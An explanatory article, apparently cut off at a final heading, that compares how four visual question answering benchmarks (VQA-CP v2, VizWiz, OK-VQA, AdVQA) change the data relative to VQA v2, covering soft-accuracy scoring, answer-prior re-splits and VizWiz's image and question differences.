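# Visual question answering under distribution shift: what VQA-CP v2, VizWiz, OK-VQA and AdVQA each change

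## The task, its scoring and the kinds of distribution shift

In visual question answering (VQA), a system receives an image and a question about it in ordinary language, and has to return a correct answer, also in ordinary language. Shown a photograph of a pizza, someone might ask "How many slices of pizza are there?", which requires counting, or "Is this a vegetarian pizza?", which requires recognizing the toppings and knowing which of them are meat. Both examples come from *VQA*, in which Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the free-form, open-ended version of the task and released a large dataset for it. They had in mind intelligence analysts and people with impaired sight, who want a particular fact from a picture rather than a general caption.

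Researchers usually train and test a VQA system on separate parts of the same dataset. The system can then score well partly by learning patterns in that dataset, such as which sport its photographs most often show. To find out how much of a score depends on such patterns, researchers test on data that differ from the training data, a situation known as distribution shift. VQA-CP v2, VizWiz, OK-VQA and AdVQA are four test sets commonly used for this purpose. They change different things, so a low score has a different meaning on each. Researchers usually compare all four with a dataset called VQA v2.

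### VQA v2

The photographs in VQA v2 come from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes with several objects in each. For the first version of the dataset, Agrawal and colleagues showed these photographs to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked each worker for a question that would stump a "smart robot" but a person looking at the picture could easily answer. Three workers each wrote a question for every photograph, and ten others answered each question with a brief phrase. Collecting ten answers allows for honest disagreement, such as when people describe the same color as "white", "tan" or "off-white".

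This first version had strong answer priors, meaning that the opening words of a question were often enough to guess the answer without looking at the image. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) set out to correct this in *Making the V in VQA Matter*. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" gave 87% accuracy. These priors arose partly because workers saw the image while writing their questions, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in an image that has none.

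Goyal and colleagues balanced the answers question by question, because a dataset with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers overall can still let a system guess from the wording of a question. In the first version of the dataset, the answer was "yes" for 98% of questions starting "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those starting "Is the man standing". For each photograph and question, the team used the internal features of an image-recognition network to find the 24 most similar photographs, then showed them to a worker. The worker picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten new workers then answered the question for the new photograph.

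Most questions in VQA v2 come with two similar photographs that have different answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (Kabir, Haque and colleagues, 2024) reproduces some of these pairs. "What color is the fire hydrant?" is paired with photographs of a red hydrant and a black one, and "Is the umbrella upside down?" is answered "yes" for one photograph and "no" for the other. A system that reads only the question cannot tell the two photographs apart, so it must get at least one answer wrong.

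The balance is incomplete. For 22% of the original questions, workers reported that none of the 24 candidates was suitable, often because the question involved a rare concept, such as a banana that is not yellow. In about 9% of cases, the most common new answer was the same as the old one. Still, the entropy of the answers within question types, which measures how evenly they are spread, rose by 56%. The finished dataset contains 204,721 photographs, 1,105,904 questions and just over 11 million answers, according to the VQA project's website. Of the questions, 443,757 are for training, 214,354 for validation and 447,793 for testing.

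Each question has a question type and an answer type. The question type groups questions by their opening words, such as "what color is", and VQA v2 has 65 such types. The answer type is yes/no, number or other.

Balancing weakened the priors in both the training and test sets. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) point out in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* that the distributions of the two sets remain similar, so any prior left in the training questions still helps on the test questions. Training and testing on VQA v2 is therefore an in-distribution (ID) evaluation, however carefully Goyal and colleagues chose the pairs.

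### Soft accuracy

With ten human answers to each question, a marking rule has to decide what counts as correct. The 2015 paper gives partial credit according to agreement. If n annotators gave exactly the answer that the system gave, the score is

min(n/3, 1).

One match earns a third of a point, two earn two thirds, and three or more earn the full point. This score is usually called soft accuracy.

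The official scoring code adds a step that many descriptions leave out. It applies the formula to nine annotators at a time, omitting each of the ten in turn, and averages the ten results. VQA's *Results Format Overview* gives consistency with human accuracies as the reason: a person who is one of the ten can be compared only with the other nine, so the machine faces nine as well. Suppose n of the ten annotators agree with the system. In n of the ten subsets the omitted person is one of those who agreed, which leaves n − 1 matches. In the remaining 10 − n subsets all n matches are still there. The averaged score is therefore

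[n × min((n − 1)/3, 1) + (10 − n) × min(n/3, 1)] / 10.

For n = 1, one subset scores 0 and nine score 1/3, so the average is 0.3. For n = 3, three subsets score 2/3 and seven score 1, so the average is 0.9.

| Annotators who gave the answer | Simple formula | Averaged over ten subsets of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 1 |

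An answer must therefore match four annotators, not three, to earn a full point. Some papers write the averaged rule as min(1, 0.3n), which gives the same values.

Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018), in *The Wisdom of MaSSeS*, discuss a real question about how the vegetables in a picture are being cut. Four annotators wrote "diced", two "cubed", two "squares" and one "with knife". A system scores 1.0 for "diced", 0.6 for "cubed" or "squares" and 0.3 for "with knife". It would score 0 for "chopped", though that is hardly a worse description. Accuracy on a test set is the average of these scores over all its questions, usually given as a percentage.

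The scoring code compares answers as strings of characters. It first puts everything in lower case, turns number words into digits, and strips articles and most punctuation, so "Two" matches "2" and "a dog" matches "dog". "Happy" and "joyful" do not match, though they mean nearly the same thing. Agrawal and colleagues accepted this limitation in 2015 because the obvious alternative, measuring word similarity, tends to group together pairs like "left" and "right", which a VQA test has to keep apart. Exact matching was also less harsh than it sounds because nearly nine in ten answers in their dataset were single words.

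Jolly and colleagues raise two objections that bear on comparisons between datasets. An answer with four votes gets full marks even when the other six annotators agreed on something else, so "yes" and "no" can both be fully correct for one question. And when no answer has four votes, no system can get full marks. The highest possible score therefore depends on how far the annotators agreed, so the same score on two datasets does not represent the same achievement. All ten annotators gave the same answer for 33% of the VQA v2 validation questions, but for only 3% of those in VizWiz. The threshold is also meant for ten answers per question, whereas Marino, Rastegari and colleagues (2019), in *OK-VQA*, collected five.

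### Classification models and generative models

How a system produces its answer also affects what it can do on unfamiliar data. For years most VQA systems were classifiers that chose from a fixed list of the most frequent answers in the training data, called the answer vocabulary. The model uses the image and the question to score each entry, and returns the one with the highest score. In the 2015 paper, the vocabulary had 1,000 entries, which covered 82.67% of the answers in the training and validation data. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues, 2022) used 3,129 entries for VQA v2, enough to make about 98% of its questions answerable.

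That coverage holds only for data like the training data. If the right answer is missing from the list, the classifier cannot give it, whatever it recognizes in the image. This alone can make a classifier fail on a test set whose questions ask for brand names or the text on a label.

A generative model writes its answer piece by piece and can produce words that never occurred as answers in the VQA training data. The multimodal language models now in general use work this way. This freedom is a disadvantage under soft accuracy, because a correct answer scores zero if its wording matches none of the annotators' answers. A classifier trained on VQA v2 answers in the annotators' short style because it chooses from a list of their answers.

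### What can shift

A little notation makes it possible to state exactly what each benchmark changes. Write V for the image, Q for the question and A for the answer, as Teney and colleagues (2020) do in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. A dataset is then a sample from a joint distribution P(V, Q, A), which gives the probability of every combination of the three. The rules of probability let one split it into three factors:

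P(V, Q, A) = P(V) × P(Q | V) × P(A | V, Q).

P(V) describes which photographs occur, P(Q | V) describes what people ask about a given photograph, and P(A | V, Q) describes which answers they give to a given question about it. A random split gives the training and test sets about the same joint distribution of V, Q and A. The test data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when their joint distribution differs from that of the training data.

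A shift in images is a change in P(V). COCO photographs come from the web, where people chose to upload them. Blind people took the VizWiz photographs with mobile phones to learn something about their surroundings, and Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *VizWiz Grand Challenge* that many are blurred, badly lit or badly framed.

A shift in questions is a change in P(Q | V). People may ask about different things or phrase their questions differently, and both happen in VizWiz, whose users spoke their questions aloud out of practical need. VizWiz users also could not see their pictures, whereas COCO workers looked at each picture before writing a question about it. The link between V and Q is therefore looser in VizWiz, and some questions concern things outside the frame. Annotators label these "unanswerable", which VizWiz treats as a fourth answer type. Because images, questions and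 answers all shift at once in VizWiz, an overall score on it cannot separate their effects.

VQA-CP v2 isolates a shift in the answers given the question type. Let T be the question type, which the first words of Q determine. The answer prior P(A | T) is the frequency of each answer among questions of one type. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues redistributed the existing VQA v2 examples so that this prior differs sharply between training and test. For example, "white" might be the usual answer to "what color" questions in training and "black" the usual one in the test. The examples themselves don't change, so a clear question about a given photograph has the same correct answer as before. A model should therefore lose a lot of accuracy if it relies on the prior, but little if it determines the color from the image. The pool of photographs also stays the same by design, but within one question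 type the photographs must differ somewhat between training and test, because a test set with more "black" answers needs more photographs of black things.

None of the three variables covers the knowledge that links image to answer, but we can add it as W, facts about the world, and treat the correct answer as a function of V, Q and W. Most questions in the original VQA data require little W. Marino and colleagues examined workers' age judgments for 10,000 questions from that dataset, and by those judgments a child of ten or younger could answer more than 78% of them. In OK-VQA, one question is which American president is associated with the stuffed toy in the image. Recognizing a teddy bear is easy, but the answer also depends on knowing that the toy was named after Theodore Roosevelt. Formally, OK-VQA shifts P(Q | V), since the photographs again come from COCO but the questions about them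 are different. The shift is hard because the new questions draw on facts that training on VQA v2 gives a model little incentive to learn.

Selection by a model's errors works on different lines. For AdVQA, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, had workers question a live VQA model about COCO photographs, and kept only questions that the model got wrong. If h is that model and P₀ is the distribution of valid questions that workers write when they are trying to fool it, the test distribution is

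P(V, Q, A) ∝ P₀(V, Q, A) × 1[h answers wrongly],

where the last term is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Workers with this aim already write different questions from workers with no opponent, and the filter then removes every success of h. With another model in its place, the same workers and photographs would yield another dataset. None of the other three benchmarks depends on a particular model's mistakes in this way.

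Researchers use "out-of-distribution" in different senses. Teney and colleagues reserve it for differences in features that are irrelevant to the task, such as the background in an object-recognition test. VQA-CP v2 fits this definition well, but OK-VQA fits it poorly because the knowledge its questions require, such as facts about Roosevelt, is relevant to the task. Agrawal and colleagues (2022) apply the term to any test examples from a distribution other than that of the training set, and only this broader sense covers all four benchmarks.

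In either sense, a test set is "OOD" only relative to a particular training set. OK-VQA's 5,046 test questions are in-distribution for a model trained on its 9,009 training questions. The same is true of VizWiz, which also supplies training data. The choice of training set matters even more for VQA-CP v2, because its test questions come from the training and validation parts of VQA v2. Ordinary VQA v2 training therefore includes many of them, along with their answers. The benchmark works as intended only if the model is trained on the VQA-CP v2 training split.

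Many recent models are pretrained on large collections of images and text before they are trained on a VQA dataset. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) describes these collections as web-scale and opaque. It may therefore be impossible to tell whether a test photograph, or the question about it, is new to such a model.

The table compares VQA-CP v2 with its own training split, and the other three benchmarks with VQA v2.

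| Benchmark | Image source | Who asked | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2 | COCO | Crowdworkers, for VQA v2 | Frequency of answers within each question type | The pool of photographs; each question and its answers |
| VizWiz | Mobile-phone photographs by blind people | The photographers themselves, aloud | Images, questions and answers, including many unanswerable questions | Ten short answers per question from crowdworkers |
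| OK-VQA | COCO | Crowdworkers asked for questions needing outside knowledge | Knowledge needed to get from image to answer | The source of photographs |
| AdVQA | COCO | Crowdworkers trying to fool a live model | Questions, kept only where that model failed | The source of photographs; ten answers per question |

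## VQA-CP v2 (2018): the same data with changed answer priors

VQA v2 has weaker answer priors than its predecessor, but a system can still score well on it without using the images. Agrawal and colleagues trained a network that received only the question, and it scored 43.01% on the VQA v2 validation set. A similar network that also received the image scored 51.61%. A rule that gave the most common training answer for each question type scored 32.06%.

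These scores depend on the training and test data having the same priors. Agrawal and colleagues therefore distrusted ordinary random splits, where nobody could tell from the score alone whether a new model beat an old one by recognizing things better or by memorizing priors better.

Agrawal and colleagues published VQA-CP, short for VQA under Changing Priors, in June 2018. The same four researchers had previously made another re-split, C-VQA, to test new combinations of familiar words. In C-VQA, the answers to each question type kept roughly their old frequencies, so a model could still rely on those frequencies. For VQA-CP, the researchers changed them. VQA-CP v1 reuses the first version of the VQA data, and VQA-CP v2 reuses VQA v2.

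### How the re-split works

Agrawal and colleagues merged the training and validation questions of VQA v2. They left out the official test questions because their answers are not public and the method needs them. They then grouped the questions by question type and correct answer. For example, "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" are in the same group if the answer to both is "white". If the dog is black, its question goes into a different group.

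Each group goes as a whole to either training or test. The procedure takes the groups one at a time and puts each in the test set unless it is already in training. Because this alone could fill the test set with words that never appear in training, the procedure also keeps a list of the question-type and answer words that occur in test groups but not yet in training groups. It then finds the unassigned group that covers the most words on the list and puts that group in training. Once the test set holds about a third of the data, every group still unassigned goes to training.

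Eight invented questions are enough to run this by hand.

| Group | Question type | Answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | what color is the | white | What color is the dog? What color is the plate? |
| B | is there a | yes | Is there a clock? |
| C | what color is the | black | What color is the car? What color is the cat? |
| D | is there a | no | Is there a boat? Is there a fence? |
| E | what kind of | white | What kind of wine is this? |

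Group A goes to the test set, which puts "what", "color", "is", "the" and "white" on the list. Group C covers four of these words, group E two, and groups B and D one each, so C goes to training and only "white" stays on the list. Group B comes next and goes to the test set, adding "there", "a" and "yes". Group D covers two of the four words now on the list and group E covers one, so D goes to training. The test set now has three of the eight questions, close enough to a third, so the remaining group, E, goes to training.

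In this training set, the answer to "what color is the" is always "black" and the answer to "is there a" is always "no". A model that learns these two rules gets all three test questions wrong. The word "white" does appear in training, in the wine example. "Yes" does not, but only because the toy set is so small. In the full dataset, "yes" and "no" are both among the thousand most common training answers.

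VQA-CP v2 has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. The training questions contain 99.01% of the content words in the test questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover 95.72% of the test answers. New vocabulary can therefore explain only a small part of any drop in accuracy. The most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "baseball" in the test set.

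Some later papers give 245,000 training questions, which is the figure for VQA-CP v1. *MUTANT* (Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) makes this mistake in an appendix, but it also reports generating 679,000 altered examples at an average of 1.5 per original, which fits 438,000 much better. *Loss re-scaling VQA* (2020) confirms the 438,000 figure by giving a total of about 658,000 questions for VQA-CP v2, which equals 438,000 plus 220,000 and matches the combined training and validation sets of VQA v2.

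*Loss re-scaling VQA* also gives a total of about 122,000 photographs. The training questions use about 121,000 of them and the test questions about 98,000, so about 97,000 must appear in both sets. Nearly every test photograph therefore also appears in training, with different questions.

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* points out that the re-split undoes much of the balancing in VQA v2. The two photographs in a balanced pair have different answers, so they belong to different groups. If one group goes to the training set and the other to the test set, a model sees the question with only one of its answers during training.

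VQA-CP v2 has no validation set. Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, relay the explanation that the answers to yes/no questions are hard to distribute differently across more than two splits. Many researchers later tuned their models on the test set instead.

### Disjoint groups and inverted frequencies

Some combinations of question type and answer occur in both training and test, which should not happen if whole groups go to one side or the other. When Teney and colleagues plotted the answer frequencies for *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, they found that the two distributions were roughly the inverse of each other, with answers that were common in training rare in the test set but still present. Similarly, Grand and Belinkov report that "no" is the answer to roughly 90% of the "is there a" questions in the training set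 of VQA-CP v1. With disjoint groups, one would expect 0% or 100%, unless all questions of that type fell on one side.

The two descriptions can both be true if annotators disagreed. Each question needs a single answer to be sorted into a group, and the annotation files supply one. The *VQA VS homepage*, which documents a later re-split of VQA v2, shows a record with a question type and one "multiple_choice_answer". But every question also has ten individual answers, and a histogram of those would count each "yes" from an annotator even when the agreed answer was "no".

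To see whether there are enough such dissenters, one can use the counts that Gurari and Grauman (2016), in *Visual Question*, made for the first version of the dataset. For yes/no questions about photographs, all ten annotators agreed in 54% of cases and exactly one dissented in 20%. In the remaining 26% there were at least two dissenters, and normally no more than five. Dissenting answers should therefore make up between

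0.20 × 0.1 + 0.26 × 0.2 ≈ 7% and 0.20 × 0.1 + 0.26 × 0.5 = 15%

of all answers. The 10% left over in Grand and Belinkov's figure lies within that range.

Accuracy scores offer another check. Agrawal and colleagues note that always giving the most common training answer for the question type should score zero on the VQA-CP test set, and they blame annotator disagreement for the 8.76% that it actually scores. On yes/no questions it scores 19.36%. Under soft accuracy, an answer that one annotator gave earns 0.3, and an answer that two to five gave earns between 0.6 and 1. If all dissenters gave the opposite answer, the rule should score between

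0.20 × 0.3 + 0.26 × 0.6 ≈ 22% and 0.20 × 0.3 + 0.26 × 1 = 32%.

The real score is a little lower, which makes sense if some dissenters wrote "maybe" or something irrelevant.

Teney and colleagues also drew answers at random in proportion to their training frequencies. If the wrong answer has 90% of the weight and the right one 10%, the expected score on yes/no questions is 0.9 × 19.4 + 0.1 × 100 ≈ 27%, and they measured 25.87%.

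So the groups can share no agreed answer even though the histograms overlap, and annotators disagree enough to produce that overlap. The match is approximate because Gurari and Grauman's counts come from the older dataset, and it doesn't rule out a few exceptions in the released files. The overlap also matters in training, because many models learn from all ten answers, weighted by how many annotators gave each, and so see some "yes" labels for "is there a" questions.

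### The drop in accuracy

Agrawal and colleagues trained each model once on the VQA v2 training set, testing it on the validation set, and once on VQA-CP v2. A single training run would not have been enough because, as *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022) explains, the VQA-CP v2 training set includes questions from the VQA v2 validation set. A model trained on VQA-CP v2 has therefore already been trained on some of the validation answers. Each drop in the table is the difference between two trained copies of a model, tested on different questions. The two training sets are almost the same size, so a shortage of data cannot be the cause of the drops.

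| Model | VQA v2 (%) | VQA-CP v2 (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer per question type | 32.06 | 8.76 | 23.30 |
| Question-only network | 43.01 | 15.95 | 27.06 |
| Simple network with question and image | 51.61 | 19.73 | 31.88 |
| Neural Module Networks (NMN) | 51.62 | 27.47 | 24.15 |
| Stacked Attention Networks (SAN) | 52.02 | 24.96 | 27.06 |
| Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling (MCB) | 59.71 | 36.33 | 23.38 |

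Even MCB, which had won the 2016 VQA Challenge, lost 23 points. Its accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 77.91% to 41.01%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Random errors would not push accuracy that low, so the model must have been choosing the wrong answer systematically, as expected if it had learned the training priors.

The drop in accuracy varied widely by question type. In Grand and Belinkov's tests on VQA-CP v1, an ordinary model scored 16.75% on "is there a" questions but 76.96% on "is this" questions. One likely reason is that a model reads the whole question and does not treat the 65 types as separate, so what it learns from one type carries over to others with similar wording. Sometimes this happens to favor the right answer.

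The ranking of SAN and NMN also changed. SAN uses the question to weight regions of the image, while NMN assembles a network from small modules to match the structure of the question. SAN led by 0.40 points on VQA v2 but trailed NMN by 2.51 points on VQA-CP v2. The modular design may rely less on priors, but the gap is small for a single split. Agrawal and colleagues made three more VQA-CP v2 splits with different random seeds, and SAN's accuracy over the four ranged from 22.69% to 26.07%, a wider spread than the gap between the models. The ranking also reversed on VQA-CP v1, though, so the reversal is probably not just an accident of one split.

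### GVQA

Agrawal and colleagues also designed a model, Grounded Visual Question Answering (GVQA), for the new setting. It builds on SAN but uses the question separately to determine what to look for in the image and what sort of answer would make sense.

For the question "What color is the dog?", one component of GVQA receives the image and the question without its opening words. It locates the dog and recognizes concepts such as "black", "dog" and "furry". Another component reads the full question, without the image, and predicts that the answer should be a color. GVQA then answers "black", the only recognized concept that is a color. Because the component that examines the image never receives the words "what color is the", it cannot learn that the usual answer to questions with that opening is "white". For yes/no questions such as "Is the person wearing shorts?", GVQA instead extracts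 "shorts" and checks whether the image contains any.

GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, against 24.96% for SAN, and it beat SAN on all four random splits. MCB still had a higher overall score than GVQA. Almost all of GVQA's gain over SAN came from yes/no questions, where it scored 57.99% against SAN's 38.35%. On questions of the answer type "other", the two were nearly level, at 22.14% for GVQA and 21.74% for SAN. GVQA also scored 3.78 points lower than SAN on ordinary VQA v2. Agrawal and colleagues thought models should still make some use of priors. They suggested that a future model could fall back on facts such as the sky usually being blue when it is unsure what the image shows.

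### Whether a drop means that a model ignores the image

In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022), Agrawal and colleagues found that newer pretrained models still lost at least 22 points between VQA v2 and VQA-CP. They concluded that the models were overfitting to answer priors and lacked "sufficient visual grounding". A model can use the image correctly and still fail when the prior changes, so a large drop on VQA-CP does not show that it ignores the image, although such drops are often read that way.

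Suppose that a model has to decide whether a dog is black or white. With V for the image and T for the question type, Bayes' rule gives the odds as

P(black | V, T) / P(white | V, T) = [P(V | black, T) / P(V | white, T)] × [P(black | T) / P(white | T)].

The first bracket is the evidence from the image and the second is the answer prior. If the image favors black by 3 to 1, but white is four times as common as black in the training data, the odds of black are 3 × 1/4 = 3/4. White then has a probability of 4/7 and is the best answer under the training prior. If black is instead four times as common in the test data, the odds become 3 × 4 = 12 and black is right 12 times in 13, but a model that keeps the training prior will still answer "white".

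This model has used the image, which lowered its probability of white from 80% to 57%. Accuracy doesn't measure that change, because the final answer is the same with or without the image. The odds of 3 to 1 also don't show whether the photograph is ambiguous. A person may see at once that the dog is black, while a model with poor vision gets only weak evidence from the same picture.

How far accuracy drops therefore depends partly on how accurately a model recognizes what is in the image. If a detector tells black from white correctly 75% of the time, its odds are again 3 to 1. With a training prior of 4 to 1 for white, the best policy on the training data is to answer "white" every time, which is right 80% of the time under the training prior and 20% under the reversed one. If the detector is instead right 90% of the time, its odds of 9 to 1 outweigh the prior, so the best policy is to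 follow the detector, and accuracy is 90% in both settings. The same rule and training prior therefore lead to a 60-point drop with the weaker detector and no drop with the stronger one. Agrawal and colleagues suggested a related explanation in 2018 for the simple image network, which had the largest drop in their table. They noted that the other models may have had more powerful visual processing.

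VQA-CP is more extreme than this example, in which a fifth of the training answers were still "black". It puts all questions with the same question type and answer in either training or test. Counting only agreed answers, the correct answer to a test question therefore has a prior of zero within its question type. Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence from the image by this prior, so the correct answer gets a probability of zero however clear the image is. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj describe the benchmark as milder than it is, with 80% yellow bananas in training and 20% in the test set.

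Real models are somewhat less constrained. Annotators disagree, so some of the missing answers remain in the training labels, and the prior odds for a yes/no question type may be closer to 9 to 1 than to infinity. The missing answers also appear in training under other question types, like the white wine in the toy set. Still, evidence of 3 to 1 for an answer cannot outweigh a prior of 9 to 1 against it. Grand and Belinkov thought that the biases in VQA-CP were exaggerated, and proposed a version with three or more splits, each with a moderate but distinct ratio of "yes" to "no".

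The 2018 results show that the models used the image. A model that ignored it should do about as well as the question-only network, but on "other" questions MCB scored 40.57% and the question-only network 7.11%. On number questions, though, MCB scored 11.96% and the question-only network 11.63%, so the image hardly helped with counting.

Zhao and Jiang (2026), in *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias*, found the same contrast in UpDn, a widely used model from 2018. They measured how often UpDn's correct answers on the VQA-CP v2 test set were both rare in training and different from the answers of a question-only model. For non-counting questions, where "rare" meant a training frequency below 1%, the share was 70.31%. For counting questions, they raised the limit to 10% because there are fewer possible answers, and the share was still only 13.20%. Most of the model's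 counts were "2", the common answer in training.

Even there, Zhao and Jiang think the model still uses the photograph. They examined UpDn's internal features and found one dimension whose value changes steadily with the number of objects, except that "2" is out of order. This kind of distortion is obvious in the features computed from the image but not in those computed from the question. They attribute the wrong count to training on too many "2" answers, which skews how the model processes the image.

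Researchers still use VQA-CP v2, mainly to compare debiasing methods, some of which exploit how the benchmark was built. In Zhao and Jiang's comparison, UpDn scores 39.94% without a debiasing method and 61.94% with theirs. LXMERT, a model pretrained on images and text, goes from 46.34% to 71.72%. They focus on models trained on the skewed data because they think the massive pretraining of multimodal language models reduces this bias. Other benchmarks test multimodal language models for language priors more directly. *VTK-Bench* (2026) lists VQA-CP alongside VLind-Bench and ViLP, which adds distracting facts to its questions. VTK-Bench also separates a model's learned expectations about answers from its tendency to accept information supplied in the prompt. VQA-CP's changed priors test only the learned expectations.

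## VizWiz (2018): photographs and spoken questions from blind users

VizWiz has its own photographs and questions, whereas VQA-CP v2 reuses those of VQA v2. The VizWiz questions come from blind people who wanted to know something about an object in front of them, such as what kind of soup they had or whether an air conditioner was set to "fan".

### From phone application to dataset

VizWiz began as a phone application, released in May 2011. A user took a picture, recorded a spoken question about it, and received an answer from crowdworkers, an image-recognition service or contacts on social media. Over four years, 11,045 people asked 72,205 questions. Gurari and colleagues built the dataset from the 48,169 questions that users had agreed to share anonymously.

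Crowdworkers transcribed the spoken questions so that nobody could recognize a voice, and the team re-saved every image to remove metadata such as the user's location. Other crowdworkers then rejected photographs that showed part of a face, a full name, an address or a bank card number. Two of the researchers reviewed the rest for less obvious risks, such as a face reflected in a window or the menu of a local restaurant.

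| Reason for removal | Questions |
|---|---|
| Personal information, found by crowdworkers | 4,626 |
| Personal information, found by researchers | 895 |
| Complex scene that might contain personal information | 725 |
| Poor image that software might make legible | 578 |
| Location | 377 |
| Indecent content | 55 |
| Other | 63 |
| Fewer than two words in the question | 7,477 |
| Total | 14,796 |

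Subtracting these from 48,169 leaves 33,373 questions, but the published dataset has 31,173. Gurari and colleagues do not explain what happened to the other 2,200.

The filtering probably biases the dataset in several ways. A blind person may well need someone to read letters, prescriptions and bank statements, but the privacy rules exclude most legible photographs of them while allowing illegible ones. In one published example, "Who is this mail for?", the annotators marked the question unanswerable. If the photograph had shown the name, the crowdworkers should have rejected it. Questions about mail may therefore look harder to answer in VizWiz than they were in the application.

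Removing suspicious scenes and poor images makes the remaining photographs a little simpler and clearer, but those two categories account for less than 3% of the questions that users agreed to share. Empty or one-word recordings account for over 15%, and a working assistant would have to respond to them. The people who declined to share their questions, a third of the original total, may also have asked about different things.

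Gurari and colleagues collected new answers because the application's original ones had come from many sources, with speed as the priority. They asked ten crowdworkers in the United States to answer each question with a brief phrase, much as for VQA v2, but added two instructions. Workers were to write "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor to answer the question, and "unanswerable" if the answer was not in the picture.

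The original release had 20,000 questions for training, 3,173 for validation and 8,000 for testing. A later release has 20,523, 4,319 and 8,000, according to *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering* (2026). The later release has 1,669 more questions in total, so some of the missing 2,200 may have been restored. Validation scores from the two releases are not directly comparable. The test answers remain secret, so researchers must submit their predictions to an online server for scoring.

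### What differs from VQA v2

Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020), in *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, measured how often the photographs have quality problems. They showed 39,181 pictures from the application to five crowdworkers each and accepted a label if at least two workers chose it. They found that 55.6% of the pictures were badly framed, 41.0% were blurred and 17.5% needed rotating. The content was unrecognizable in 14.8%.

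The questions differ partly because people spoke them. Some open with "Hi" or "Okay", and others lack a beginning because the user started talking before the recording began. "Oven set to thanks?" is presumably the end of a polite question about an oven's temperature. Other recordings ran too long and include remarks that were not part of the question. The median question is still only five words long.

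The most common question in VizWiz is "What is this?". *Vision Skills Needed to Answer Visual Questions* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) estimates that about 26% of the dataset's questions are variants of it. These questions barely narrow down the answer, which could be anything in the house.

Zeng and colleagues also asked crowdworkers which skills each question required. Five workers reviewed each of 22,204 answerable questions from VizWiz and 5,034 from VQA v2, and a majority vote decided whether a question required each skill.

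| Skill needed | VizWiz (%) | VQA v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects | 93.25 | 97.91 |
| Reading text | 45.33 | 5.72 |
| Recognizing colors | 22.06 | 16.70 |
| Counting | 1.49 | 16.56 |

Questions that require reading text are about eight times as common in VizWiz as in VQA v2, while counting questions are about eleven times as common in VQA v2 as in VizWiz. The counting ratio may be somewhat too high, since Zeng and colleagues chose their VQA v2 sample to cover all answer types rather than to match their natural frequencies. The difference in reading is too large for this sampling to matter much. Nearly half of the answerable VizWiz questions require reading, and training on VQA v2 gives a model few examples of it.

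Only 824 of the 3,000 most common answers in VizWiz are also among the 3,000 most common in VQA v2. For 28.63% of VizWiz questions, at least half of the ten annotators wrote "unanswerable" or "unsuitable image".

Most unanswerable questions in VizWiz have causes other than poor image quality. Chiu and colleagues found that the share of unanswerable questions rose from 28.7% to 58.7% when the content of a picture was unrecognizable, but only 30.2% of the unanswerable questions had such a picture. In most of the other cases, the photograph shows something recognizable but not what the person asked about, such as the wrong side of a package. Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, adds that some VizWiz recordings are not questions, such as "Hello, this is another try."

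### Baseline scores in both directions

Gurari and colleagues tested three networks that had done well on VQA v2. The first, from Goyal and colleagues, uses the image and the question. The second adds attention to regions of the image, as SAN does, and the third, UpDn, applies attention to detected objects. The team tested each network as trained on VQA v2, after fine-tuning on VizWiz, and after training from scratch on VizWiz alone. They also tested the VizWiz-trained versions on VQA v2. Scores are soft accuracy from 0 to 1.

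| Training data | Test data | Goyal and colleagues | With attention | UpDn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | VizWiz | 0.137 | 0.145 | 0.134 |
| VQA v2, then VizWiz | VizWiz | 0.466 | 0.469 | 0.475 |
| VizWiz | VizWiz | 0.465 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| VQA v2, then VizWiz | VQA v2 | 0.300 | 0.318 | 0.304 |
| VizWiz | VQA v2 | 0.218 | 0.228 | 0.219 |

Because the annotators often disagreed, humans scored only 0.75 on VizWiz when Gurari and colleagues compared each annotator's answer with the other nine.

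Gurari and colleagues attribute the scores of about 0.14 largely to vocabulary, because the models could choose only from common VQA v2 answers. But vocabulary cannot be the whole explanation, because Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues later calculated that a VQA v2 vocabulary limits accuracy on VizWiz to 43.6%, about three times what the models achieved. The models must often have chosen a different answer when one that would have earned credit was available.

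Pretraining on VQA v2 made almost no difference to the overall score on VizWiz. It helped on yes/no questions, where Goyal and colleagues' network scored 0.675 after fine-tuning and 0.597 when trained from scratch, but these make up only 4.80% of the questions.

In the reverse test, models trained on VizWiz also did poorly on VQA v2, so the difficulty is not just that VizWiz is harder. The best of them scored 0.318, and none scored above 0.110 on questions of the answer type "other". Most of their success came from yes/no questions, where guessing gets about half right. The fine-tuned models had started out as good VQA v2 models, so they had lost much of that ability. They now chose from the 3,000 most common VizWiz answers and could not give VQA v2 answers missing from that list.

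### Where the gain from fine-tuning comes from

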